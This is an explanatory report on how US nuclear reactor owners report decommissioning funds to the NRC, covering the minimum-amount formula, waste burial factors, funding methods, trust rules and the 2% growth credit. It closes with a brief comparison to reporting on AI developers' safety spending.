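# Decommissioning funding reports to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and whether the model could apply to AI safety

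## Decommissioning and the duty to report on its funding

In the United States, the owner of a nuclear power reactor must set money aside while the reactor runs to pay for cleaning it up after it closes. At least every two years, the owner must report on that money to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and regulates their safety. In this decommissioning funding status report, the owner states how much it has saved and compares that with a minimum it calculates from a formula in federal regulations. The NRC calls the owner a licensee, since the duty comes with the licence.

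In *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, Kock (2026) told the agency's commissioners that the decommissioning funds for the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. The funds for another 23 reactors, already in decommissioning, held about $11.5 billion.

### What decommissioning covers

After a reactor shuts down permanently, its vessel, other components and the concrete surfaces of its rooms remain radioactive. The NRC now defines decommissioning as safely removing the facility from service and reducing the remaining radioactivity to a level that allows the agency to end the licence and release the property. The owner may seek release without restrictions or under conditions that limit later use. The NRC's original regulatory definition, published in the Federal Register (1988), covered only release without restrictions.

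The NRC's definition of decommissioning excludes much of what a layperson would count as closing a nuclear plant. The NRC treats the removal of spent fuel, which is used and highly radioactive, as part of operating the plant. The definition also excludes demolishing uncontaminated buildings and cleaning up nonradioactive pollutants such as acids and heavy metals. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), owners must pay for spent fuel and site restoration with money separate from their decommissioning funds. So an owner can meet the NRC's funding minimum and still lack the money to clear the site.

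### Dismantling at once or after storage

An owner can dismantle a reactor soon after it closes, or leave it standing for decades first. In prompt dismantling, which the NRC calls DECON, workers remove or decontaminate the radioactive equipment and structures and ship the waste to a disposal site. This generally takes five years or more. Under safe storage (SAFSTOR), the owner maintains and monitors the closed reactor while its radioactivity decays, then dismantles it.

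Prompt dismantling frees the site much earlier, but storage exposes workers to less radiation and leaves less waste to bury. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1999) noted that storage may also suit an owner who has a second reactor still running on the same site, or who is waiting for the Department of Energy to take the spent fuel. Storage also gives the decommissioning money more time to grow. Most owners keep it in a trust fund, an account outside their control, and the NRC has let owners count on some of that growth since 1998.

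Either way, the owner must normally finish decommissioning within 60 years of closing the reactor. The NRC arrived at this figure by adding the time needed for dismantling to a storage period of about 50 years. Some commenters on the draft wanted to limit storage to 30 to 50 years, because waiting longer would do little more to reduce doses or waste. Others thought that even a limit of a century was too strict. The agency settled on 60 years and will consider a longer schedule only when public health and safety require one, for instance because there is nowhere to send the waste or because dismantling might endanger a reactor next door. It also declined to forbid entombment, in which the owner encases the radioactive parts in a material such as concrete and waits for the radioactivity to decay, but it expected owners to have trouble showing that an entombed reactor would reach safe levels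 within about a hundred years.

### Why the money needs watching so far ahead

The NRC licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can extend the licence by 20. Decommissioning is allowed to take another 60 years, so the last bills may arrive more than a century after the reactor first produced power. A company can pay for a large repair to a working plant from future revenue, but a closed reactor earns nothing, so its owner needs savings, another business, or somebody else who still has to pay. By then the company may have been sold or gone bankrupt.

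The NRC has no general authority over its licensees' finances. It is concerned with decommissioning funding because it has a duty to protect people from radiation. In the Federal Register, it reasoned that poor planning or funding could lead to higher doses for workers and the public, more radioactive waste and more contaminated sites.

While preparing its first decommissioning funding rule, the NRC proposed letting utilities keep the money in their own accounts. A study it commissioned found that this gave enough assurance, because each of the six troubled utilities in the study was worth substantially more than its decommissioning costs. After the consultant finished the analysis, Public Service of New Hampshire filed for bankruptcy. The NRC decided that it could not count on protecting money held by a utility from its creditors, and it dropped the option.

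The record for reactors is better than this worry might suggest. The NRC uses the term "legacy site" for a facility in decommissioning whose owner cannot finish the work, for technical or financial reasons. The NRC (2011) counted six at the end of 2010. None was a power reactor, and all had handled radioactive material for other purposes. According to the Federal Register, commenters on an earlier rule had similarly argued that they saw no evidence that any reactor licensee had lacked the money to finish decommissioning safely.

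Still, the other facilities show how decommissioning funds can fall short. In one case, a parent company reorganised without the NRC's approval and left the clean-up to a subsidiary with few assets and low profits, which could pay for only a small portion of the work. This risk is not limited to small facilities, since reactor owners can have parent companies too.

### Regulated and merchant owners

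The size of the risk depends a good deal on how the owner gets its revenue. Traditionally, a utility held a monopoly in its area, and in return a state commission set its prices to cover its reasonable costs, including decommissioning. Part of what each customer paid went into the trust fund. If the fund fell behind, the commission could let the utility charge customers more to make up the shortfall. GAO found that, as of 1999, commissions had allowed owners to keep collecting from customers even after a plant closed early, and bankruptcy courts had allowed the same for bankrupt owners.

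A merchant owner, which the NRC calls a "non-electric utility", sells power at market prices and has no such customers. Once its reactor closes, it may have no sales revenue. It may also be a subsidiary that a holding company set up to isolate the risks of selling on the open market, in which case limited liability protects its richer parent. The NRC gave both as reasons for closer oversight in 2011.

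Some owners fall in between, because a state can end price regulation and still require electricity customers to pay a separate charge for decommissioning. The NRC calls this a non-bypassable charge because customers cannot avoid it by switching supplier. The NRC lets an owner rely on a gradually growing fund alone if regulated rates or such a charge will cover the full cost. A merchant owner must cover any shortfall from the start, either by paying the money into the fund or with backing such as a parent company guarantee, which is a promise to pay that requires the parent to pass a financial test.

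### How the duty to report grew

Until July 1988, the NRC asked licensees only to certify that they would have the resources to decommission their plants. A public interest group had petitioned for firmer rules in 1977. By the time the agency's first rule on decommissioning funding took effect, it had licensed 114 plants.

That rule created the minimum. The NRC had first proposed a flat $100 million for every reactor, adjusted for inflation. Many commenters objected that no single figure could fit most plants, so the agency adopted a formula that accounts for a reactor's type and size. It described the resulting amount as a reference level, which was evidence that the owner was planning early for "the bulk of the funds" and not an estimate of the actual cost. A cost estimate for the particular reactor would follow five years before its expected closure.

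The 1988 rule did not require owners to report their fund balances regularly. State and federal rate regulators were already monitoring the funds, as the NRC (1998) explained in a press release, but they would not monitor a deregulated utility's fund. By 1999, at least 18 states had moved to open their electricity industries to competition.

To find out what the NRC had been missing, GAO compared the savings of 76 licensees at the end of 1997 with what each should have saved by then. Under its most likely assumptions, 36 were behind, though 21 of those seemed to be catching up. Under pessimistic assumptions 72 were behind, and under optimistic ones 8 were. These differences came entirely from the assumptions about matters such as future costs, investment earnings and the working life of plants, which is a reason to treat any single verdict on a fund with care.

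The NRC's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Power Reactors* (1998) introduced the reporting duty. Owners had to file their first reports by 31 March 1999 and new ones at least every two years after that. The NRC asked for annual reports if a plant was within five years of closing, had already closed, or was involved in a merger or acquisition. Some utilities had suggested reporting every three or five years, while several state commissions supported a two-year interval. One commenter wanted owners to report only the fund balance unless the NRC had particular concerns. The NRC insisted on more, including the required amount, the payments still to come and the assumptions behind the projections.

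The paperwork was light, at an average of eight hours per response by the NRC's estimate. The NRC also expected the reports to be well worth its own staff's time, since utilities were paying millions of dollars a year into these funds. But it did not require all owners to save faster in case their plants closed early, because it considered that too arbitrary. GAO complained in 1999 that the NRC had not decided what it would do with the reports. The agency had set no threshold for an unacceptable level of financial assurance and no criteria for responding to one.

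In 2002 the NRC also took over supervising the terms on which trustees hold the money, which had been the rate regulators' job. It had planned to cover every licensee, but after utilities and others objected that this would duplicate the rate regulators' work, it applied most of the new terms only to owners whose rates were no longer regulated.

The 2011 rule dealt with closed reactors, whose owners already had to report on their funds each year. It mainly changed the content of those reports. The NRC now required owners to state how much they had spent, how much remained and how much the rest of the work would cost. The change affected 12 reactors at the time, and the first fuller reports were due by the end of March 2013. Regularly comparing the remaining funds with the remaining costs matters most for a merchant owner, who cannot recover the extra money from customers if the work costs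 more than expected.

The rules may change again. In mid-2026 the NRC proposed to allow more tailored funding requirements for advanced reactors.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

These rules all serve one legal standard, which is that a licensee must provide "reasonable assurance" that money will be available for decommissioning. NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, the regulation that governs the reports, defines this phrase for power reactors as "a series of steps". The licensee must certify that it will provide at least the minimum amount, adjust that amount every year, use a funding method that the NRC accepts, and report on its progress. A licensee that does all this has given reasonable assurance, even though nobody can yet know whether the money will be enough.

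When NRC staff review a report, they first compare the fund and any guarantees with the required amount. If the total is too small, they project how much the fund will grow before and during decommissioning. Because this growth counts, a reactor with decades left to run can pass with much less in its fund than the work would cost today.

Reasonable assurance is weaker than a guarantee, but the NRC has rejected some plausible arrangements because they did not provide it. In 1998 it considered letting owners who had lost regulated rates pay into their funds faster. It refused because such an owner might fail before completing the payments. It also considered accepting certificates from state commissions that future rates would cover the cost. The commissions advised against this, saying that no commission can bind its successors. In both cases the agency had to consider who would pay if the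 owner could not, which takes judgement as well as calculation.

Companies that develop advanced AI pose a similar problem. They earn money now from systems that may cause harm later, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether they put enough money, staff and computing power into preventing that harm. A similar report, measured against a formula, might show whether they do. But a reactor owner is saving for a defined job, which ends when the NRC terminates the licence. It is much less clear what the equivalent job would be for an AI developer, or who could estimate its cost.

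## The formula that sets the minimum amount

To work out its minimum, a reactor owner looks up a base amount in a table, which gives the cost of decommissioning a reactor of that type and size in January 1986 dollars. The owner then multiplies the base amount by an adjustment factor to bring it up to current prices. Both the table and the factor are in 10 CFR 50.75, the regulation that governs the funding reports.

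To use the formula, an owner needs to know only its reactor's type, heat output and region of the country, and where the radioactive waste would go. The rest comes from published price data. For their 2025 reports, owners could use Short and Toyooka's *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (2025), which is Revision 20 of NUREG-1307, a guide to the formula. The NRC has updated the guide every two years in recent years.

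### The 1986 table

| Reactor type | 3,400 MWt or more | Between 1,200 and 3,400 MWt |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water reactor | $105 million | $(75 + 0.0088P) million |
| Boiling-water reactor | $135 million | $(104 + 0.009P) million |

P is the reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces, in megawatts (MWt). It is roughly three times the reactor's electrical output. For a reactor below 1,200 MWt, the owner sets P to 1,200.

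Every commercial reactor operating in the United States is one of these two types. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water that cools the core stays in a closed loop and heats a second loop, which makes the steam. In a boiling-water reactor, the cooling water turns to steam and drives the turbine, so the turbine and much of the machinery around it become contaminated. This contamination probably accounts for much of the extra $30 million.

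A reactor's size has a fairly small effect on the base amount. For a pressurized-water reactor, the base at 1,200 MWt is $85.6 million, about four-fifths of the base for a large reactor with about three times the heat output. Above 3,400 MWt, the base stops rising. In the draft of Revision 20, Short and Toyooka do not expect the formula to apply directly to small modular and advanced reactors, because their designs differ so much from the large plants on which the table is based.

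The NRC lets an owner certify an amount based on a site-specific estimate, which is a detailed costing of the work at one plant, but the amount may not be lower than the formula minimum. Using an estimate can therefore only raise the amount, and few owners do so. NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* (2025) counted four. One of the estimates was $921 million for Unit 1 at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The owner used the formula for Unit 2 at the same site, which gave $550 million.

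### Where the weights came from

The adjustment factor must be at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B measure how many times higher the costs of labour, energy and waste burial are than in January 1986. The three weights are the shares that these items had in the total cost in 1986, so they add up to 1.

Pacific Northwest Laboratory, an NRC contractor, supplied the figures. In 1978 it published a detailed study of decommissioning a reference pressurized-water reactor, and in 1980 it published another for a reference boiling-water reactor. It issued addenda in 1988 that restated the costs in 1986 dollars.

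| Cost in 1986 ($ million) | Pressurized-water | Boiling-water | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, materials and services | 66.67 | 86.95 | 0.65 |
| Energy and waste transport | 14.39 | 16.38 | 0.13 |
| Waste burial | 22.48 | 29.98 | 0.22 |
| Total | 103.54 | 133.31 | 1.00 |

All of these figures include a 25% contingency for costs that the planners could not foresee. Burial's share of the cost was the same for both reactors, to the nearest percentage point. The shares of labour and energy differed slightly, so the NRC averaged them and applied one set of weights to both reactor types. The $105 million and $135 million in the regulation are a little above the two totals.

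The formula's "labour" category also covers waste containers, special equipment, supplies, outside contractors, insurance and licence fees. Staff labour made up only $18 million of the $66.7 million in this category for the pressurized-water reactor, yet the formula raises the whole amount in line with pay. It also adjusts the whole cost of shipping waste in line with the price of fuel, although hauliers also have to pay for drivers and trucks.

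Such shortcuts matter more as the figures age. Short, Bierschbach and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Assessment of the Adequacy of the 10 CFR 50.75(c) Minimum Decommissioning Fund* that the NRC had not updated the formula since 1988, even though it had newer cost studies from the mid-1990s. They judged the formula's estimates too low for items such as project management and too high for the unit cost of waste disposal. The regulation still contains the same base amounts and weights.

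### How owners find L, E and B

L comes from the Employment Cost Index, in which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks what private employers spend on pay and benefits. The Bureau reset this index to 100 in December 2005, so the owner has to multiply the growth before that date by the growth since. In the Midwest, labour costs had reached 2.08 times their 1986 level by the end of 2005, and the index then rose to 160.7 by early 2024. Multiplying 2.08 by 1.607 gives an L of 3.34.

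The other regions range from 3.20 in the South to 3.56 in the Northeast. The 1986 base is the same everywhere, so these differences reflect how fast pay has grown in each region since then. The formula makes no allowance for regions where pay was already high in 1986.

E combines two of the Bureau's producer price indexes. The index for industrial electricity rose from 114.2 in January 1986 to 300.3 in March 2024, a factor of 2.629. The index for light fuel oil rose from 82.0 to 360.8, a factor of 4.400. For a pressurized-water reactor, electricity has a weight of 58% and fuel oil 42%, which gives an E of 3.373. The weights for a boiling-water reactor are slightly different and give an E of 3.444. The regulation calls for regional data, but Short and Toyooka use one national figure for each type of reactor.

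The NRC has the same laboratory, now called Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, work out B for each revision of NUREG-1307, because no statistical agency publishes an index of the cost of burying radioactive waste. The laboratory starts with a list of the radioactive items in the reference reactor, from the vessel wall to used filters. The list includes features of each item that affect the price, such as weight, volume, radioactivity and number of packages. The laboratory prices every item at a disposal site's current rates, adds up the results and divides the total by the cost of burial in 1986.

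The largest entry on the list for a pressurized-water reactor is contaminated material from buildings other than the containment, at 13,510 cubic metres (about 477,000 cubic feet). At the Utah disposal site's price of $198 per cubic foot for oversize debris, plus an assumed 10% tax, burying it costs $103.9 million, nearly half of the $223.2 million that Short and Toyooka calculate for burying everything on the list.

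The list has barely changed since the original studies. The main addition is equipment that plants had to install after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. So B changes with the price of burial but not when owners find ways to bury less.

Some of the prices are also hypothetical. US rules sort low-level waste into Classes A, B and C, with stricter requirements for each successive class. A few parts from around the core are too radioactive even for Class C, and the laboratory prices them as if a low-level waste site would accept them. For the pressurized-water reactor, their disposal is priced at $32 million before the extra fees for out-of-state waste. Short and Toyooka say this may be a significant overestimate, since denser packaging and deep geological disposal might be cheaper. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC seeks clear path for GTCC waste disposal* (2026), the NRC proposed rules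 in June 2026 that would create a clear disposal route for this waste. An actual price might then replace the hypothetical one.

### A worked case

For a pressurized-water reactor of at least 3,400 MWt in the Midwest, where no state has a disposal site, the base amount is $105 million and the 2024 factors are L = 3.34, E = 3.373 and B = 12.405.

$105 million × (0.65 × 3.34 + 0.13 × 3.373 + 0.22 × 12.405)

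= $105 million × (2.17 + 0.44 + 2.73)

= about $561 million

The same sum with the factors for 2022 gives $578 million. The parts of each total, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Component | 1986 | 2022 | 2024 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, materials and services | 68 | 210 | 228 | 41% |
| Energy and waste transport | 14 | 51 | 46 | 8% |
| Waste burial | 23 | 317 | 287 | 51% |
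| Total | 105 | 578 | 561 | 100% |

Burial's share of the total has risen from 22% to about half. The formula still gives burial a weight of 0.22, but that weight applies to 1986 prices. Since then, burial has become more than twelve times as expensive, while labour and energy costs have little more than tripled. A 10% change in the price of burial now changes this reactor's minimum by about $29 million, compared with $23 million for the same change in labour costs.

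The $287 million in the table is well above the $223 million that the laboratory calculated for burying the waste. Most of the difference appears to be the contingency. Dividing $223.2 million by the B of 12.405 gives a 1986 burial cost of $18 million, which is the original study's $22.48 million without its 25% contingency. The base amount includes that contingency, so the formula adds it again on top of current prices.

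The formula gives $700 million for a large boiling-water reactor in the same region. The draft of Revision 20 shows this calculation as a sample but misprints B as 11.297. The correct value is 11.658, as in the draft's list of factors, and the printed total is right.

### Why the minimum depends on where the waste goes

A 1985 federal law made each state responsible for its own low-level waste and let states form compacts, or agreements to share a regional disposal site. Most compacts never opened one. Three compact sites operate today, at Richland in Washington State, Barnwell in South Carolina and Andrews County in Texas. Richland has accepted waste only from its own compact and a neighbouring one since 1993, and Barnwell has accepted waste only from its own compact since 2008.

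The fourth site, at Clive in Utah, belongs to no compact, and its operator, EnergySolutions, takes Class A waste from anywhere in the country. Texas also accepts waste from other states, but the sender must petition the Texas compact's commission and pay higher fees. The state limits outside waste to 30% of the site's licensed capacity. For a reactor with no compact site, the formula therefore uses Clive's prices for Class A waste and the Texas site's prices for the rest. In the 2023 reports, owners used this scenario for 71 of the 93 operating reactors.

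The table below shows how the choice of disposal site affects the minimum for the Midwest reactor in the worked case. Only B changes. The labour and energy factors stay the same, so the figures are illustrations and not the minimums of actual plants.

| Where the waste goes | B in 2024 | Minimum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Texas only, for compact members | 6.650 | 428 |
| Utah and Washington State | 9.471 | 493 |
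| Utah and Texas, for compact members | 10.923 | 526 |
| Utah and Texas, for reactors with no compact site | 12.405 | 561 |
| Utah and South Carolina | 12.813 | 570 |
| Washington State only | 13.260 | 580 |
| South Carolina only | 39.197 | 1,179 |

The laboratory divides all of these costs for every site by the 1986 cost of burial at Richland, so B measures differences between sites as well as the rise in prices over time.

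Reactors with the same base amount can have different minimums. The NRC lists a 2024 minimum of $416.5 million for each of the two reactors at Comanche Peak in Texas, and $558.8 million for each of the two at Braidwood in Illinois. All four are pressurized-water reactors above 3,400 MWt, so they have the same base of $105 million, but Braidwood's owner must provide assurance for $142 million more per reactor.

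A third plant, Vogtle in Georgia, helps separate the causes. It has the same base as the other two and is in the same labour region as Texas, but like Braidwood it has no compact site, and its minimum is $549.4 million per reactor. The price of burial thus accounts for $133 million of the gap between Comanche Peak and Braidwood, and faster pay growth in the Midwest for about $9 million. The Texas site may charge compact members no more than $100 per cubic foot for Class A waste, before surcharges, which is about half Clive's quoted price for oversize debris.

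Owners with access to a compact site can influence their own minimum, because the NRC lets them choose the scenario that best fits their situation. The minimum for each reactor at Catawba in South Carolina is $558.8 million, which matches the scenario that sends Class A waste to Utah. If the owner planned to bury everything at Barnwell, the minimum would be about $1.17 billion. The owner of the Columbia plant in Washington State seems to have chosen the scenario that uses Richland alone, which fits the plant's minimum of about $700 million. Sending Class A waste to Utah would have lowered that minimum by roughly $80 million.

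It makes sense to let owners choose because they know their options best, but their choice is an assumption about shipments that may be decades away. In South Carolina, that choice affects the minimum more than anything about the reactor itself.

### One price quote and the fall since 2022

State authorities set or limit the rates at the three compact sites. EnergySolutions sets its own prices at Clive, and Utah's regulator does not review them. The laboratory gets the Clive prices by asking EnergySolutions for a quote.

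For Revision 20, the company quoted prices about 13.5% lower than two years earlier for nearly every kind of waste. The calculated cost of burying the waste of a pressurized-water reactor with no compact site fell from $246.6 million to $223.2 million, and B fell from 13.711 to 12.405. The Texas rates had not changed, so the whole reduction came from the lower Utah prices. For boiling-water reactors with no compact site, the calculated burial cost fell by 5.2%.

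For the Midwest reactor in the worked case, cheaper burial lowered the minimum by $30 million and cheaper energy lowered it by another $5 million, while higher labour costs added $18 million. The owner therefore had to show about $18 million less than two years earlier, even though labour costs had risen by more than 8%. In its notice on the final version of the *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (2025), the NRC said it expected minimums to be lower on average than in 2023.

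If burial has become cheaper, owners need less money. The quote may be too high, because it leaves out volume discounts, which Short and Toyooka say can be substantial. Still, the savings required for most of the country's reactors depend heavily on one company's current list prices. This is odd, because many of those reactors will not ship their decommissioning waste until the 2040s or later, and the formula does not smooth out temporary dips or spikes in price.

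Between 2012 and 2024, the minimum for a large boiling-water reactor in the Midwest rose by 3%, from $679 million to $700 million. Labour costs in the region rose by 40%, but the burial factor, B, fell from 14.160 to 11.658, which offset much of the effect of inflation. Some of that fall may reflect a change of method, since the 2012 figure assumed a generic disposal site and later ones use actual prices at sites in Utah and Texas.

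By contrast, the minimum for a similar reactor that uses only the Richland site rose from $457 million in 2012 to $602 million in 2022, then to $701 million in 2024 after the cost of disposal there rose by about 31.5%. Washington State caps the yearly revenue of the site's operator, so the rates depend on the amount of waste expected there and can change sharply from year to year. The 2023 reports used this scenario for only one reactor.

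The burial factor could fall further. Much of the debris from a decommissioned plant is only slightly radioactive, and since 2000 the NRC has let some owners send such material to hazardous-waste landfills and, in a few cases, to municipal ones. Revision 20 includes no prices for these landfills, but the NRC planned to study them for Revision 21. They could make a large difference because so much of the list is bulky, lightly contaminated material.

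The formula covers only the waste from decommissioning. It assumes that owners use their operating budgets to dispose of everyday waste, but an owner whose compact has no disposal site may store some of that waste at the plant until the reactor closes. Short and Toyooka warn that the volume could become significant at plants that run for more than 40 years, and the NRC suggests in the foreword to the draft that owners may want to set aside extra money for it.

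## Where the money is held and how its growth is counted

The formula sets how much money an owner must be able to provide, but not where it comes from. The NRC accepts the following methods, which owners can combine.

| Method | How it works | Which reactor owners may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | The owner deposits the money before the reactor starts up or before the licence changes hands | Any |
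| External sinking fund | The owner makes regular deposits over the years | On its own, only owners with regulated rates or a non-bypassable charge that will cover the cost |
| Surety bond, letter of credit or insurance | A financial company promises to pay | Any |
| Parent company guarantee | The owner's parent promises to pay | Any whose parent passes a financial test |
| Customer contracts | Buyers of the electricity commit themselves to paying for decommissioning | Any, if the NRC accepts the terms |
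| Statement of intent | A government body declares that it will obtain the money when necessary | Federal bodies only |

The NRC will also consider any other arrangement that gives equivalent assurance.

### Who may rely on future deposits

An owner who prepays can deposit less than the full cost of decommissioning, because the deposit doesn't have to cover that cost until the reactor is due to close. The owner can count some of the growth expected before then.

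A sinking fund requires much less money at the start, so in its early years it holds only a small part of the decommissioning cost. The rest depends on the owner still making deposits decades later. The NRC accepts this where customers will supply the money through regulated rates, and it assumes that cities, rural cooperatives and public agencies that set their own rates are in the same position. If rates cover only part of the cost, the owner may use a sinking fund only for that part.

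A merchant owner's future deposits depend on the price of power and on the company's survival, so the owner may use a sinking fund only if it also has a guarantee, from the outset, for the money not yet deposited.

Whether a company can use a sinking fund for decommissioning depends on who will pay into it, so a company that sells power on the open market can still qualify. In the 2023 *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, written when the power company Vistra was buying several other reactors, the NRC staff treated the owner of Comanche Peak in Texas as a merchant when they judged whether it could afford to run the plant. They still accepted a sinking fund for decommissioning because retail customers in Texas pay a non-bypassable charge into it.

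Contracts with customers can serve a similar purpose for a merchant owner. The buyers must agree to pay their share of decommissioning whether or not the reactor is running, and even after events that would normally excuse them from a contract. The payments go into the sinking fund. The NRC may examine the buyers' finances as well as the contract, since the arrangement depends on their ability to pay.

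Federal bodies may simply state in writing that they will find the money when they need it. State and local governments may use such a statement for research reactors but not for power reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation with seven power reactors, has built up trust funds anyway. According to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* (2025), the funds held about $3.3 billion at the end of 2024.

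### Bonds and guarantees

A surety bond is a financial company's promise to pay if the owner does not. The NRC's conditions guard against the issuer dropping a struggling owner just before the bond is needed. The bond must either have no end date or renew automatically, and an issuer that wants to cancel must give at least 90 days' notice before the renewal date. If the owner does not provide an acceptable replacement within 30 days of being notified of the cancellation, the issuer must pay the full amount into the decommissioning trust before the bond expires, and the NRC does not have to prove that the owner has defaulted.

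A parent company guarantee involves no outside firm and sets no cash aside, so it depends on the parent's ability to pay. An owner that passes a financial test may also guarantee its own costs, unless a parent company holds most of its voting shares.

### Keeping the fund away from its owner

Whether the owner pays once or in instalments, the money must be kept in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside the administrative control of the owner, its subsidiaries and its affiliates. The account must be in the United States, and a state or federal agency must either hold the money or regulate the institution that does. These requirements reflect what was learned from Public Service of New Hampshire's bankruptcy.

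For merchant owners, the NRC also limits what the fund can buy. Its managers may not buy shares or bonds of the owner, of any other company that owns or operates a power reactor, or of their affiliates. They also may not buy into a mutual fund that has at least half its money in the securities of nuclear owners or their parent companies. They may buy index funds and other broad funds, as long as no more than 10% of the trust is indirectly invested in companies with nuclear plants. Trusts could keep forbidden investments made before the rule came out.

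A decommissioning fund invested heavily in nuclear companies' shares would be a poor safeguard, because a serious accident or a long slump in power prices could hurt the whole industry at once. The fund would then lose value just as the plant's owner ran short of cash.

A merchant owner may not manage the investments itself or direct individual trades, except in a fund that tracks a market index. The outside manager must meet the standard of care that the law or another regulator sets or, if there is none, act as a prudent investor would. GAO has since criticised the NRC for not checking whether funds stay within the investment limits.

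The owner must also give the NRC 30 working days' notice of any important change to the trust agreement, and the trustee may not accept the change if the agency objects within that period. Owners that already had trust conditions in their licences when the rule took effect in December 2003 may keep those conditions instead.

Regulated utilities, like other owners, must give the same 30 working days' notice before withdrawing money if decommissioning has not started, unless the payment is for taxes or the fund's running costs. The draft of this requirement drew more responses than any other part of the rule, according to the Federal Register. Some commenters pointed out that the NRC had not identified any improper withdrawals, and that there was no reason to expect an independent trustee to allow one. The NRC kept the requirement because a regulated utility might withdraw money without its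 rate regulator's knowledge. It expected the burden to be small because early withdrawals would be very rare.

These rules protect the money from the owner and its creditors, but not from market losses. Callan (2021), an investment consultancy, found that 22 investor-owned utilities held a median of about 62% of the money in shares and 36% in bonds. The median trust returned 13.6% in 2020. Total balances rose by about $8 billion that year, and nearly all of the increase came from investment gains, since utilities deposited only $248 million.

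The next few years were more uneven. The NRC's *2021 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* lists $702 million in the fund for Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One. The *2023 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* lists $659 million, and two years later the fund had risen to $879 million.

### The 2% credit

The NRC does not let an owner project its fund forward at whatever rate the market has recently paid. An owner may normally assume earnings of up to 2% a year above inflation. The projected balance at shutdown is then

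current balance × 1.02ⁿ + later deposits and their growth

where n is the number of years until the reactor closes. At this rate money grows by about half in 20 years and doubles in 35. An owner that needs $550 million at closure, 20 years from now, can pass with $370 million today.

For a fund mostly in shares, 2% is a fairly cautious assumption. But the NRC's tables state both the projected balance and the required amount in today's dollars, which makes sense only if decommissioning costs rise no faster than prices in general. If they rise faster, the fund has to earn more to keep up. The median forecast in Callan's study was that costs would rise by 3.1% a year, in which case a fund would need to return about 5.2% a year to gain 2% a year on costs.

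How long an owner can count growth depends on the target it uses. An owner that uses the formula minimum can count growth until shutdown, plus a partial credit for the first seven years of dismantling, when the unspent part of the fund is still earning. An owner with a site-specific estimate can count growth until the licence ends, if the estimate specifies a period of safe storage. Growth of 2% a year over 50 years of storage multiplies the money by 2.7. An owner may therefore find it easier to pass with a site-specific estimate than with the formula, even if the estimate is much higher.

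The partial credit can decide a close case. For the Perry reactor in Ohio, the NRC projected a fund of $652 million at an expected shutdown in 2026, against a minimum of $697 million. If the owner spent the $697 million evenly over seven years while the remaining money earned 2%, it would need about $651 million at the start, almost exactly the projected amount. The table does not show whether Perry passed on this basis. Kock said only that a projected balance below the minimum is not necessarily a shortfall, because the staff also consider later growth and the pace of withdrawals.

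In July 2025 Perry's owner, Vistra (2025), announced that the NRC had extended the plant's licence to 2046. By then, 2% growth would bring the existing fund to nearly $1 billion without new deposits.

The 2% limit has one exception. An authority that sets the owner's rates, such as a state commission, can specifically authorise a higher figure, and the regulation sets no ceiling on it. The exception is easier to defend for these owners than for others, since the same authority can make customers pay more if the returns disappoint. Over 30 years, $100 million becomes $181 million at 2% and $324 million at 4%. The NRC's tables combine growth with future deposits, so they don't show which owners use a higher rate. The agency's newer licensing rules, known as Part 53, keep both the 2% credit and the exception, according to the copy on the website CustomsMobile.

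### Three reactors that passed

Kock reported that all 94 operating reactors had demonstrated adequate funding in the 2025 review. That finding is a forecast of the money available at decommissioning, and it can be true of very different funds. Amounts in the table below are in millions of 2024 dollars. The 2% growth column is a simple calculation from the current balance, and the other figures are the NRC's.

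| Reactor | Expected closure | Fund at end of 2024 | Same fund at closure with 2% growth | NRC's projection at closure | Required amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginna | 2029 | 670 | 736 | 737 | 496 |
| Vogtle 3 | 2062 | 39 | 81 | 996 | 549 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 2036 | 360 | 448 | 415 | 921 |

Ginna, in New York State, hardly needs the forecast. Its fund could lose a quarter of its value and still cover the minimum.

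**Vogtle 3**, in Georgia, only began commercial operation in 2023, and its fund holds 7% of the minimum. Growth at 2% would roughly double the existing money by 2062. The remaining $915 million or so of the projection must come from later deposits and their earnings. Reaching that amount at 2% growth would take deposits of about $17 million a year in 2024 dollars for more than 37 years. Deposits of about half that size would reach the minimum.

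The owners are a regulated utility, an association of cooperatives and public power bodies, so they can rely on these deposits. The forecast therefore depends mostly on electricity customers in Georgia, who must keep paying until the 2060s. If the reactor closed early, these customers might have to keep paying for a plant that no longer produced electricity, as GAO found customers elsewhere had done. A merchant owner with the same fund would have to provide several hundred million dollars in cash or guarantees immediately.

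**Beaver Valley 1**, in Pennsylvania, has a merchant owner. The NRC projects that its fund will hold $415 million when the plant closes, only 45% of the site-specific estimate of $921 million. If the fund then grew at 2% a year, it would reach the full estimate after about 40 years, around 2076, leaving some 20 years for dismantling before the 60-year limit.

This calculation leaves out the cost of looking after the plant during storage. In the first year, a fund of $415 million would earn about $8.3 million above inflation. If upkeep and security cost more than that, the fund would shrink in real terms. The $921 million may already include some of this spending, in which case paying for it would also reduce the remaining bill, but money the owner spends early no longer earns returns.

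The starting figure, the NRC's projection for 2036, is $33 million lower than the $448 million that plain 2% growth would give, and the table does not show why. Starting from $448 million, the gap would close in about 36 years.

The 2025 table does not give the basis for this reactor's finding, but documents from the previous reporting round describe the arrangement at that time. Vistra and Energy Harbor's *Application for Order Consenting to Transfer of Licenses and Conforming License Amendments* (2023) described a prepaid trust, a site-specific estimate and a $61 million surety bond. The companies noted that an owner with a site-specific estimate may count 2% growth throughout decommissioning. The NRC accepted the arrangement.

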